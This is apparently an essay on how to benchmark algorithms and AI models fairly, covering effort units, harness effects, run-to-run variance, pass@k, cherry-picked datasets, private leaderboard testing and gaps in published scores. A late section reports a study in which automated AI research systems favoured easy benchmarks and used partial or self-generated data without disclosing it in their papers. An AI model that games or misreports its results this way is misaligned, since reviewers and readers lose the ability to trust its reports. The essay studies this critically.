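Johnson therefore argued that "run the code for an hour" doesn't define an algorithm. He recommended stopping after a fixed number of operations, such as branching steps, and reporting both the running time and the quality of the answer for each number. Later researchers who repeat the run with the same number on a faster machine should get answers of the same quality, and they can see how much the running time has changed. An author can still work out a one-hour comparison from these data, as long as the paper also reports the operation counts.

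Johnson also objected to running a heuristic to the end but reporting only the time until it first found its best answer. A program could stop at that point only if it had some way to tell that no better answer would follow. Someone testing an AI agent would make the same mistake by reporting the cost of the successful attempt without the cost of the failed ones.

### Steps or seconds?

Hooker had a stricter rule for research, which was to measure only what the theory predicts. The two hypotheses about branching rules were about the size of the search tree, so he thought the experimenter should count its nodes, the points at which the solver chooses a variable. The computer's speed and the programmer's skill then don't affect the result, as long as the program is correct. Hooker compared this to an astronomer simulating a galaxy, who doesn't care that the simulation runs faster than the galaxy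 evolves.

Johnson valued counts as explanations but also wanted running times. Suppose one branching rule explores 10,000 nodes at 1 millisecond each. Another examines the formula more carefully, so it explores 2,000 nodes but takes 20 milliseconds on each. The second rule's tree is one fifth the size, but the search takes 40 seconds instead of 10. Johnson had seen studies that reported only the number of subproblems, which could have hidden a difference like this. His slides add that counts may be useless for comparing algorithms that approach a problem in different ways.

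Hooker's answer to the example was that if smaller trees take more work per node, the researcher should develop a theory of that too, and count the terms the solver deletes from the formula. This works for solvers that share the same operations, but someone choosing between two programs with no operations in common still needs to know how many seconds each takes.

### Converting times between machines

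Researchers can make running times more comparable by calibrating their machines. Each researcher runs a standard program on public instances of several sizes and publishes the times alongside the new results. The DIMACS challenge on the TSP used a TSP heuristic as its standard program, with instances from 1,000 to 10 million cities. If this program takes $u_n$ seconds for $n$ cities on the researcher's machine and $a_n$ seconds on a reference machine, then

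$$\text{normalised time} = \text{measured time} \times \frac{a_n}{u_n}.$$

Suppose the standard program takes 10 seconds on the researcher's machine and 40 on the reference machine. A new heuristic that takes 6 seconds on the researcher's machine then has a normalised time of 24 seconds.

The calibration needs several sizes because large instances don't fit in a processor's fastest memory, which slows some machines more than others. On one machine in Johnson's slides, 1,000 runs of the standard program on 1,000 cities took 29 seconds in total, but a single run on a million cities took 480 seconds. Both the algorithm and the machine contribute to that increase.

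Early data from the challenge suggested that normalised times could still be wrong by a factor of two. If two programs have normalised times of 20 and 30 seconds, we can't tell which is faster, but we could if the times were 20 and 200 seconds. The SAT Competition avoids this problem within each year by running all solvers on identical machines.

### Performance profiles

Researchers also need a way to combine times from many instances. A few very slow instances can dominate an average, and a solver that fails on an instance has no solution time to include. In *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, Dolan and Moré point out that dropping every instance on which some solver fails is unfair to the most reliable solvers. Researchers can instead penalize failures, as the SAT Competition's PAR-2 score does, but they then have to choose the size of the penalty.

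Dolan and Moré instead compare each solver with the fastest one on each instance. If solver $s$ takes time $t_{p,s}$ on instance $p$, its performance ratio is

$$r_{p,s} = \frac{t_{p,s}}{\text{best time of any solver on } p}.$$

The performance profile $\rho_s(\tau)$ is the share of instances on which this ratio is at most $\tau$. An instance that a solver fails on never counts towards its share. Here are invented times, in seconds, for three solvers on five instances:

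| Instance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 240 | 60 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | failed | 50 | 40 |
| 5 | failed | 80 | 100 |

On instance 1, the ratios are 1 for A, 30 for B and 10 for C. Doing the same for the other instances gives these profiles:

| Within this factor of the best time | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fastest) | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
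| 10 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 30 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

A is most often the fastest, but C is the better choice for someone who needs every instance solved and can wait. Dropping instances 4 and 5 would give average times of 13 seconds for A, 190 for B and 87 for C, and would hide A's failures.

Dolan and Moré found a similar pattern when they tested four real solvers on control and estimation problems. LOQO was fastest on about 61% of the problems. SNOPT was fastest less often but solved over 90% of the problems, so it suited users who cared more about getting an answer than about speed.

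A profile compares each solver with the best one, so it can give the wrong order for the others. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) warns against using a profile to decide which solvers are second and third. In the example, B is ahead of C at a factor of 2, by 60% to 40%. If we remove A and recalculate the ratios, C is ahead by 80% to 60%.

A data profile, which *A note on using performance and data profiles for training algorithms* (2017) credits to Moré and Wild, avoids this problem. It gives the share of problems a solver finishes within a fixed budget, adjusted for the number of variables in each problem. Without that adjustment, a budget of 100 seconds gives 60% for A, 60% for B and 100% for C, regardless of which other solvers are compared.

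Performance profiles and data profiles would both work for AI agents, with effort measured in dollars instead of seconds. Data profiles suit a leaderboard better, because every new model that solves a task more cheaply than any earlier model would change the performance profiles of all the older models.

### A unit of effort for AI models

Nobody has found a machine-independent unit that reflects how much work an AI model does. METR's human task times, for example, measure the size of a task, not the work a model does on it.

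The number of tokens a model writes doesn't depend on the speed of the hardware. But a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, so token counts have the same weakness as counts of search nodes. Models also divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports replacing a limit of 175,000 characters with one of 175,000 tokens in a test made up mostly of grids. This changed little because OpenAI's models split the grids into one token per character, but in ordinary English a token usually covers several characters. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens, which saves customers money only if the price per token hasn't risen to match.

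**Tool calls and actions.** One tool call may list the files in a folder, while another may run a program that searches millions of positions. A model that can write its own programs can therefore do a lot of work in few calls.

Actions are a better unit when the test itself defines them. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by acting. Its score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, because the benchmark is meant to measure how quickly a player learns from experience. This follows Hooker's rule of measuring what the theory is about. The foundation had expected models to need more actions than people even when they won. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's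 models. But an action count leaves out the computation used to choose each action.

Measuring effort in dollars lets a buyer compare any two models, or a model with a person. But providers can change their prices at any time, and a price includes whatever profit or discount the provider chooses. The cost of human effort also depends on what is counted. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also calculated that the energy a tester's brain used would cost about 0.067 cents if bought as electricity. These figures differ by a factor of about 19,000, so "cheaper than a human" means little without specifying which human cost is meant.

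**Wall-clock time.** Users care how long they wait, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives times along with scores. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes per task, and Astra scored 72.6% in about 40. These times come from simulations of delay. Real times depend on how busy the provider's computers are, and outsiders can't run a calibration program on those computers. Outsiders could time a standard prompt before each test, but the speed may change during the test.

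*Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) also discusses counting arithmetic operations, which measures the total work even when many processors share it. For a closed model, only the provider can count them. An outside tester can report the tokens read and written, the prices at the time of the test and the elapsed time, so that readers can at least recalculate the cost when prices change.

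### Cost and score together

The results for GPT-6 Astra show why a price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These are the scores and total costs:

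| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The highest effort setting cost the least with both harnesses, and it also got the best score with the standard harness. A plausible reason is that a model that thinks longer before each action needs fewer actions, and so rereads the game's history fewer times. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation, and the explanation doesn't account for why the model did better with no reasoning than with a little.

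The adapter also shows that the units of effort are not interchangeable. It used 49% fewer tokens on games solved with both harnesses, its runs took about 73% less time overall, and at maximum effort it reduced the cost by 34%. These figures cover different sets of runs, but someone who saw only one would get the wrong idea of the others.

More often, a better score costs more. In 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best contest entry scored 24% on the older ARC-AGI-2 benchmark at $0.20 per task, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20. Paying eleven times as much for about 14 more points is worthwhile only for some uses, so readers need both the score and the cost.

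### When the computer changes the score

According to Johnson's slides, the machine has a major effect on running time but only "possible effects" on solution quality. The machine can change an AI agent's score, because the agent installs software and runs programs on it.

Anthropic measured this effect after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a run as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit.

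Removing the limit raised the score by 6 percentage points. The reasons changed along the way:

- Between the strict limit and three times the recommended amount, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score stayed within the range of chance. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.
- Beyond that, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. The extra resources let the model use methods that would not have worked before.

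In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a lot of standard software. Under a tight memory limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A tight limit therefore favours the second approach, and a score is hard to interpret unless the limit is reported with it.

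The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several Claude models but didn't test other companies' models rigorously. It recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match.

Anthropic's remedy is also a kind of calibration. Johnson's method converts times from one machine to another, while Anthropic looks for a range of resource limits within which the machine hardly affects the score. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that range went up to about three times the recommended resources. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported in a May update that some of the largest gains came from repairing tasks with mismatched resources. In *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Marten credits Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, with that version's method for calibrating resources.

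### Counting the cost of tuning

Johnson wanted authors who use different settings for different instances to choose them by a defined procedure, describe that procedure in the paper and include the time it takes in every running time they report. He objected when authors explained only that they had found the settings "after experimentation". He had no objection to an author who used one group of settings for every instance and reported it.

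Suppose a heuristic takes 5 minutes with its normal settings and 1 minute with the best settings for a particular instance. If finding those settings takes 50 trial runs of a minute each, the total time is 51 minutes. But if one search finds settings that work for 1,000 instances, the search adds only 3 seconds per instance.

The guidelines by Eimer and colleagues come from COSEAL, a research network that studies how to choose and configure algorithms automatically. The guidelines focus on comparing methods fairly. An author who tunes a new method should tune the established ones with the same budget and care, document how, and report results on instances not used for tuning. As a simple check on a method for automatic tuning, the guidelines suggest testing whether it beats random search that is given two, four or ten times the resources.

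They are less strict than Johnson about counting tuning effort, noting that some researchers include it but that this isn't common. The difference matters less than it seems, because Johnson's rule covers settings that change from instance to instance, where the user has to repeat the search each time. Hooker thought controlled experiments made the question of fair tuning unnecessary, since a researcher can test many settings and report the effect of each.

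Eimer and colleagues want authors to examine and document prompts as carefully as other settings. The other parts of a harness also affect the score, so Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* reports scores for combinations of a model and an agent program, not for models alone.

### 70.3% or 100%?

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 using a provider adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

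OpenAI had argued for an adapted setup in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The harness in use at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also cut off the oldest part of any history that grew too long. OpenAI turned on two settings, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised long histories. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

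The case for the 100% score is that it reflects how people use the model. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both have these settings on. The adapted score also meets Johnson's rule, because the adapter doesn't change from game to game, ARC Prize has published how it works, and the reported cost covers the whole run. The settings are general features of OpenAI's products, so they are unlikely to suit only these games.

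ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it gives every company's model the same simple interface, with all the information needed to solve each game. It also thinks an artificial general intelligence should be able to manage under these conditions by deciding for itself what to write down. For someone comparing models from several companies, 70.3% is the score to compare with the other models' standard scores.

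But a common harness doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Johnson objected to comparing programs with their speed-up tricks switched off, and the same objection applies here, because a model that relies on its private reasoning loses more under the standard harness than one that writes everything in its notes. The 70.3% is therefore Astra's score with one particular kind of memory, not its score without help. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a harness that lowers a model's performance could make it look safer than it is.

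Adapted scores from different companies are comparable only if similar care went into each adapter. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a related trade-off. Testing the best that models can do means using commercial products such as Claude Code, which makes results harder to reproduce. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. The 30-point gap shows how much of the result depends on the harness.

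### Why the best run misleads

Scores also vary when the model, harness and machine stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. A score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model always choose the most likely next token. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may therefore be luck. Averaging four independent runs would halve the standard deviation.

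Reporting the best run makes the problem worse. Johnson pointed out that the best result comes from the tail of the distribution, so another researcher is less likely to reproduce it than the average. Papers also tend to report it alongside the time for a single run, although finding it took many runs. ARC Prize's headline score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra is a mild example, since it is the highest of six scores and the lowest was 96.7%.

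But many people do run a heuristic several times and keep the best answer. Johnson advised treating "make $k$ runs and keep the best" as an algorithm of its own, and reporting its typical result and total time. The simplest way to estimate the typical result is to repeat the whole procedure many times, but this wastes data. Johnson recommended pooling all the runs and calculating the expected best of $k$ results drawn at random from the pool with replacement.

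Suppose four runs find tours of length 100, 102, 104 and 110, and we want the expected best of two. There are 16 equally likely pairs of draws. The best length is 100 in 7 of them, 102 in 5, 104 in 3 and 110 in 1, so the expected best is

$$\frac{7 \times 100 + 5 \times 102 + 3 \times 104 + 1 \times 110}{16} = 102.$$

The average of a single run is 104. An author who reported the best tour of all four would give 100.

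### Estimating pass@k

AI researchers use a similar measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 runs and we want to know its chance with five attempts. Its single-run success rate is 0.20. Johnson's method, with repeated draws allowed, gives

$$1 - \left(\frac{8}{10}\right)^5 \approx 0.67.$$

The standard pass@k formula draws five *different* runs from the ten. With $n$ runs and $c$ successes, it is

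$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = 1 - \frac{\binom{8}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}} = 1 - \frac{56}{252} \approx 0.78.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of five runs that contain no success.

The standard formula gives the better estimate, though this example seems to suggest the opposite. If the model's true success rate is 20%, the chance of at least one success in five new attempts is 67%. Johnson's method matches this here only because exactly two of the ten runs succeeded, and other sets of ten could contain more or fewer successes. Over many sets, the standard formula averages 67%, while Johnson's method averages 59% because it can draw the same run twice, and a repeated run adds no new chance of success. The difference almost disappears with a large pool. For 20 successes in 100 runs, Johnson's method gives 67% and the standard formula gives 68%.

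Ten runs are too few for a reliable estimate by either method. The standard formula would give 0.50 with one success instead of two, and 0.92 with three.

For a suite of tasks, the tester has to calculate pass@k for each task and then take the average, because models with the same single-run score can have different pass@k scores. Suppose two models both succeed in half of all their runs. The first always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass@5 is still 50%. The second has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so its pass@5 is 97%.

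Repeated attempts also cost money. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success per attempt, each attempt costs $1, and a program checks every answer. If the user stops at the first success or after five attempts, the average cost is $3.36 per task, for a 67% chance of success. A model that succeeds 67% of the time in a single $3 attempt is cheaper for the same success rate, but this isn't obvious from a table of single-run scores and prices per attempt.

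This calculation depends on having a way to check the answers. Someone with five tours can measure them and keep the shortest, and a proof checker can pick out a valid proof. But if someone gets five different answers to a legal question and picks one at random because they can't tell which is right, their chance of being right is still the single-run rate of 20%.

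## What gets reported and what is left out

Someone who reads that a model scores 72% usually can't tell how many attempts the developer made, on how many tasks, or which results the developer left out. Johnson's eighth principle, to report the full story, is meant to prevent this. He wanted authors to say how many instances and runs an average is based on, show how widely the results vary, report anomalies and avoid printing more digits than the data support.

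Suppose a model solves 42 of 58 tasks. Its score is 72.41%, but one more success would have made it 74.14%, so the decimals mean nothing. The standard error is about 6 points. Readers can work this out if they know there were 58 tasks, but otherwise they may take 72.41% for a precise measurement.

An average can also hide an odd result. Suppose five runs of a model score 70%, 70%, 65%, 65% and 30%. The average is 60%, and leaving out the last run raises it to 67.5%. Dropping that run is reasonable if a computer crashed during it, but if the model sometimes fails badly, the 30% is the most important result of the five. Readers can judge whether to count the run only if the author reports it and says what caused the low score.

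Many computer scientists have left out such details. *Does Systems Research Measure Up*, an older audit of papers on computer systems, found that more than 40% of the results came with no statistical information, not even the number of runs.

### How choice alone makes a winner

An author can report every published result in full and still mislead readers by choosing which tasks to publish. In this invented example, three systems each get a score out of 100 on six tasks:

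| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **81** | **78** | 70 | 74 | 67 | 68 | 73 |
| B | 70 | 72 | **80** | **78** | 61 | 59 | 70 |
| C | 64 | 66 | 62 | 60 | **74** | **70** | 66 |

A is the best system overall, but B leads on tasks 3 and 4, averaging 79 to A's 72, and C leads on tasks 5 and 6, averaging 72 to A's 67.5. C's developer could report results only for tasks 5 and 6 and call C the best system without publishing a single incorrect number.

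There are 15 ways to choose two tasks from six. A leads on 10 of these pairs, B on four and C on one. Picking a pair at random will therefore usually give the right winner, but an author who looks at the results first can make any of the three win. Publishing four tasks makes this harder, because A leads on 14 of the 15 possible sets, B on one and C on none.

If A, B and C were versions of one company's model, the company could also report the score of whichever version did best on each task. The average would then be 76.8, which none of the three achieves. Branford and Kraft quote a remark by Yann LeCun about Llama 4 that describes this practice.

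### Thirteen forecasting methods

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much a method's ranking can be improved by selecting which real results to report. They took 13 forecasting methods, seven classical statistical methods and six neural networks. Researchers had previously presented many of these as the best available. Roque and colleagues ran the methods on datasets about subjects such as tourism, traffic and retail sales, and ranked them by percentage error. (The text gives 13 datasets, but the table lists 14.) They then looked for the combination of datasets on which each method ranked highest.

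| Datasets chosen | Methods that could come first | Methods that could reach the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |

Most studies in the field use about four datasets. By choosing which four to use, an author could rank any of 6 of the 13 methods first and any of 10 in the top three. Going from three datasets to six reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, but 10 methods could still reach the top three.

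TCN, one of the neural networks, could come first on as many as six chosen datasets, although its rank on single datasets ranged from 1st to 13th. The rank of ETS, a classical method, varied much less. DeepAR, whose developers had originally tested it on three datasets, was the weakest method overall.

These percentages show what authors could report by choosing datasets selectively, not how often they do so. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, and a method counts as a possible winner if it ranks first in at least one of these selections, by however small a margin. Some of the datasets are also closely related, such as the monthly, quarterly and yearly series from one forecasting competition, so four datasets may be less varied than they seem.

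When a paper reports results on four datasets, a reader can't tell whether the author chose them before or after seeing the results. An author who chose them afterward may not have meant to mislead anyone. A researcher who tries a new method on ten datasets may decide that it is intended for the kind of data on which it worked, and report only the datasets of that kind.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

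AI developers can also choose among versions of a model. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that shows users two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into a score for each model. Ignoring ties, the chance that a model with score $R_A$ beats one with score $R_B$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A model 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, and one 17 points ahead should win 52%.

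In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected samples of these votes between January and March 2025. They identified 27 unreleased Meta models that were on the site shortly before Meta launched Llama 4. Google had 10, and university labs had none. Developers could keep these models' scores private. According to the conference version of the paper, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second.

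To find out how much a developer could gain from this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The team discloses that several of its members work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

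LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulations. A summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects that these figures depend on the assumed differences between variants. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

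Differences in the margin of error help to explain the gap. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 50 is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 27 about 2. LMArena's 11 points therefore correspond to a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible for equally good variants with thousands of votes each. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, which means a standard deviation of about 11 if these are 95% intervals. With margins like that, the best of 27 equally good variants would look more than 20 points better than it is.

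If the variants differ in quality, the gain can be larger, but part of it is genuine because the developer has found a version that users prefer, as new votes will confirm. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find such versions. Even then, a ranking that compares the best of one company's 27 variants with another company's only entry doesn't show which company generally builds better models.

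LMArena also denies that private testing was a secret privilege. It says its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. But it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy hadn't made this clear.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dates from April 2026. If a developer tested a model privately before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until it has enough post-release votes. This reduces the effect of luck, but if the old votes still count, adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would only halve an 11-point bias. Developers can still test many variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and set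 a public limit on variants, such as three at a time.

Willison (2025) quotes the operators as saying that Meta's entry was a version customised to appeal to voters, and that they were adding the publicly downloadable version separately. The score therefore didn't belong to the model that people could download. A developer who wants an early score for an unreleased model must now confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release.

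### When AI systems choose the benchmarks

Some AI systems now plan experiments, run them and write the papers. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two of these systems would pick easy benchmarks. They invented a task that no model could know from its training data, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. They made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty and gave them random five-letter names.

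In each run, a system received the dataset names in a new random order, with the best previous score on each, and had to choose four. The previous scores were invented too, and higher on the easier datasets.

Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of these it took the first four on the list. This is a poor way to choose, but it doesn't favour easy datasets, because the order was random.

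The other system, The AI Scientist v2, did favour easy datasets. There were five levels of difficulty, so choices that ignored difficulty would take about 20% from each. The system made 18.0% of its choices from the easiest level when it wasn't shown the previous scores, and 47.1% when it was. It chose before running any experiments, so it wasn't selecting datasets on which its own method had done well. It may have treated a high previous score as a sign of a good benchmark. Whatever the reason, a reader of the finished paper would see results mainly from easy datasets.

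Both systems also sometimes used only part of a dataset, or data they had generated themselves, without mentioning it in the paper. To test whether reviewers could catch such problems, Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, barely better than chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. The two systems ran on language models that are now old, and newer ones may choose benchmarks more sensibly. But people can leave the same facts out of their papers, so logs and code should help reviewers check human-written work too.

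### What published scores leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines how much information accompanies published AI scores. As of June 2026, its collection had 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

Their most basic check is whether an entry includes the settings needed to repeat the test. An entry is one model's result on one benchmark by one measure, such as accuracy. Every entry should give the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum number of tokens the model could write. Entries for agents should also include an evaluation plan and limits such as the time allowed.

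| What they checked | Share |
|---|---|
| Entries missing at least one basic field | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Entries missing the token limit | 95.6% |
| Entries missing the temperature | 93.9% |
| Agent entries missing the plan and limits | 100% |
| Model–benchmark pairs that only one party reported | 98.2% of 49,865 |

For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outsider had published results. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers' entries contained none.

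Given the last row of the table, readers can seldom compare one party's score with another's. When they can, the scores may differ widely. For example, GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations.

Missing details can explain such gaps. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), the project that supplies most of these results, gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model with published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8. The two testers used different harnesses. Readers who don't know this may think the gap is an error, or may compare the lower score with a later model's higher one and mistake the difference for progress.

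### Limits of the audit

An empty field in the collection doesn't necessarily mean that the original publication omitted the information. The temperature may appear in an appendix that the import program didn't read. This could also explain part of the contrast between developers and outsiders, since testing software records settings automatically and company announcements usually don't include them. Some models don't let users set a temperature.

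In the audit, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, or 3 out of 28. This mostly reflects how few benchmarks the project had summarized, rather than how little developers had documented. Many of the fields come from summaries that a language model writes from a benchmark's papers and web pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a summary had 93% of the fields filled in and those without had 11%.

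The program that matches different names for the same model or benchmark also makes mistakes. In a manually checked sample, it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. Some apparent disagreements between scores may therefore come from comparing different models or benchmarks. For example, Reuel and colleagues report that one organisation scored Llama 3.2 at 20.9% on MMLU-Pro and another scored it at 61.8%. But Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so these may be scores for different models.

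The audit also can't detect selective reporting, because it covers only published results. It misses the datasets a forecaster tried and dropped, and the scores of models that a company tested privately and never released. A result can have every field filled in and still be the best of 27 results. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their completeness score measures documentation, not the quality of the test, and warn that developers may present it as a measure of quality.

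### Out of how many?

A percentage means little to readers who don't know what it is a percentage of. In the Evaluation Cards data, scores from different parties differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 7.2% of the pairs that more than one party had reported, but in 51.9% of the 181 cases where several organisations had scores on the same measure. The second figure is a better guide to how often comparable scores differ by this much.

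Some reports give the number of successes but not the number of attempts. In an invented example, a company announces that its new model has solved or made progress on 300 open mathematics problems. The company doesn't mention that these were 10% of the 3,000 problems the model tried.

A mathematician who needs one of the results can ignore the 3,000 attempted problems, because a correct proof is correct however many other problems the model failed to solve. But someone deciding whether to give the model a new problem needs to know that it makes progress on about one in ten. Readers also need the number of attempts to compare models. Another model with 500 reported results would have a success rate of 20% if it had tried 2,500 problems, but only 1% if it had tried 50,000.

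The 10% would also need explaining. It counts partial progress as well as full solutions, so the rate for full solutions is lower. The figure depends too on which problems the company chose, since 3,000 minor questions from recent papers would be a different test from 3,000 famous problems.

### Shared formats and reporting standards

Every Eval Ever is an attempt to put all published results into one format. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and how the score works. It can also include the model's answer to every question. Because the project accepts incomplete records, it had grown to 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks by May 2026, but many records lack important details. Averaged over the 31 formats that results came in, only 23% of records gave the temperature.

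Answers to individual questions are especially useful because they can reveal anomalies that an average hides. Batzner and colleagues ran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with official records. On one reasoning benchmark, the official answers for a model called Pythia were all empty and scored zero. When they ran the same model themselves, it produced answers and scored low, but above zero. Someone who saw only the official average would have mistaken a technical fault for a failure of the model.

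A shared format can also stop people from comparing numbers that have the same name but different definitions. For example, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, but the calculation can divide the model's total error by either the number of tokens or the number of words. On the same text, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 using tokens and 8.79 using words.

Reporting standards instead set out what developers should write. STREAM, from 2025, covers how developers' reports on new models describe tests for chemical and biological dangers. The US standards agency NIST published draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. A standard can call for unpublished facts, which no import program would find. But Reuel and colleagues observe that forms evaluators have to fill in by hand have not been widely adopted in the past, so they built their own system to collect information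 automatically.

### Preregistration and outside testers

Preregistration is meant to stop authors from choosing results after seeing them, which neither a shared format nor a reporting standard does. Before running a test, the researcher publishes a plan that names the tasks, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the main comparison. Readers can then check whether the paper follows the plan. In the forecasting example, an author who had named four datasets in advance would have had one combination to report instead of 715 to choose from.

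Preregistration is harder to enforce for AI benchmarks than for medical trials. A trial takes years and involves many people, so it is hard to run one secretly and register it afterwards. A developer can run a public benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score and then register a plan as if the run hadn't happened. Preregistration also doesn't suit exploratory work, where researchers look through a model's failures without knowing what they will find. They can still report such work if they label it as exploratory.

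A protocol for AI tests called PREP-Eval exists, but there is little sign that benchmark developers preregister their work. The Evaluation Cards format has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and that field is empty for all 635 benchmarks.

Contests such as the SAT Competition can achieve the same thing without relying on the entrants' honesty, because the organisers choose the instances and publish the results.

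If an outside organisation runs every new AI model on the same benchmarks and publishes all the results, developers can't leave out the low scores. But outside testers may get lower scores than the developer if they don't know which harness suits the model.

Outside assessors also depend on developers for access to anything that isn't public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that companies usually grant this access through private contracts and can influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the results are published. If a company can suppress an outside assessment, it can select which results get reported, as it can with its own tests.

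### Does any of this change behaviour?

The clearest example of a change comes from Arena. Singh and colleagues reported that it had stopped, or nearly stopped, showing 205 of its 243 public models to voters, although it listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of all retired models and marks scores as preliminary, as described above. LMArena had promised both changes in its reply to public criticism. But it didn't adopt the proposals to publish every private score and limit the number of variants, which would have disadvantaged developers most.

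Arena and the SAT Competition can set conditions because developers want to appear in their rankings. Journals and conferences have similar power over authors, and Luo and colleagues recommend that these venues require logs and code for research done by AI systems.

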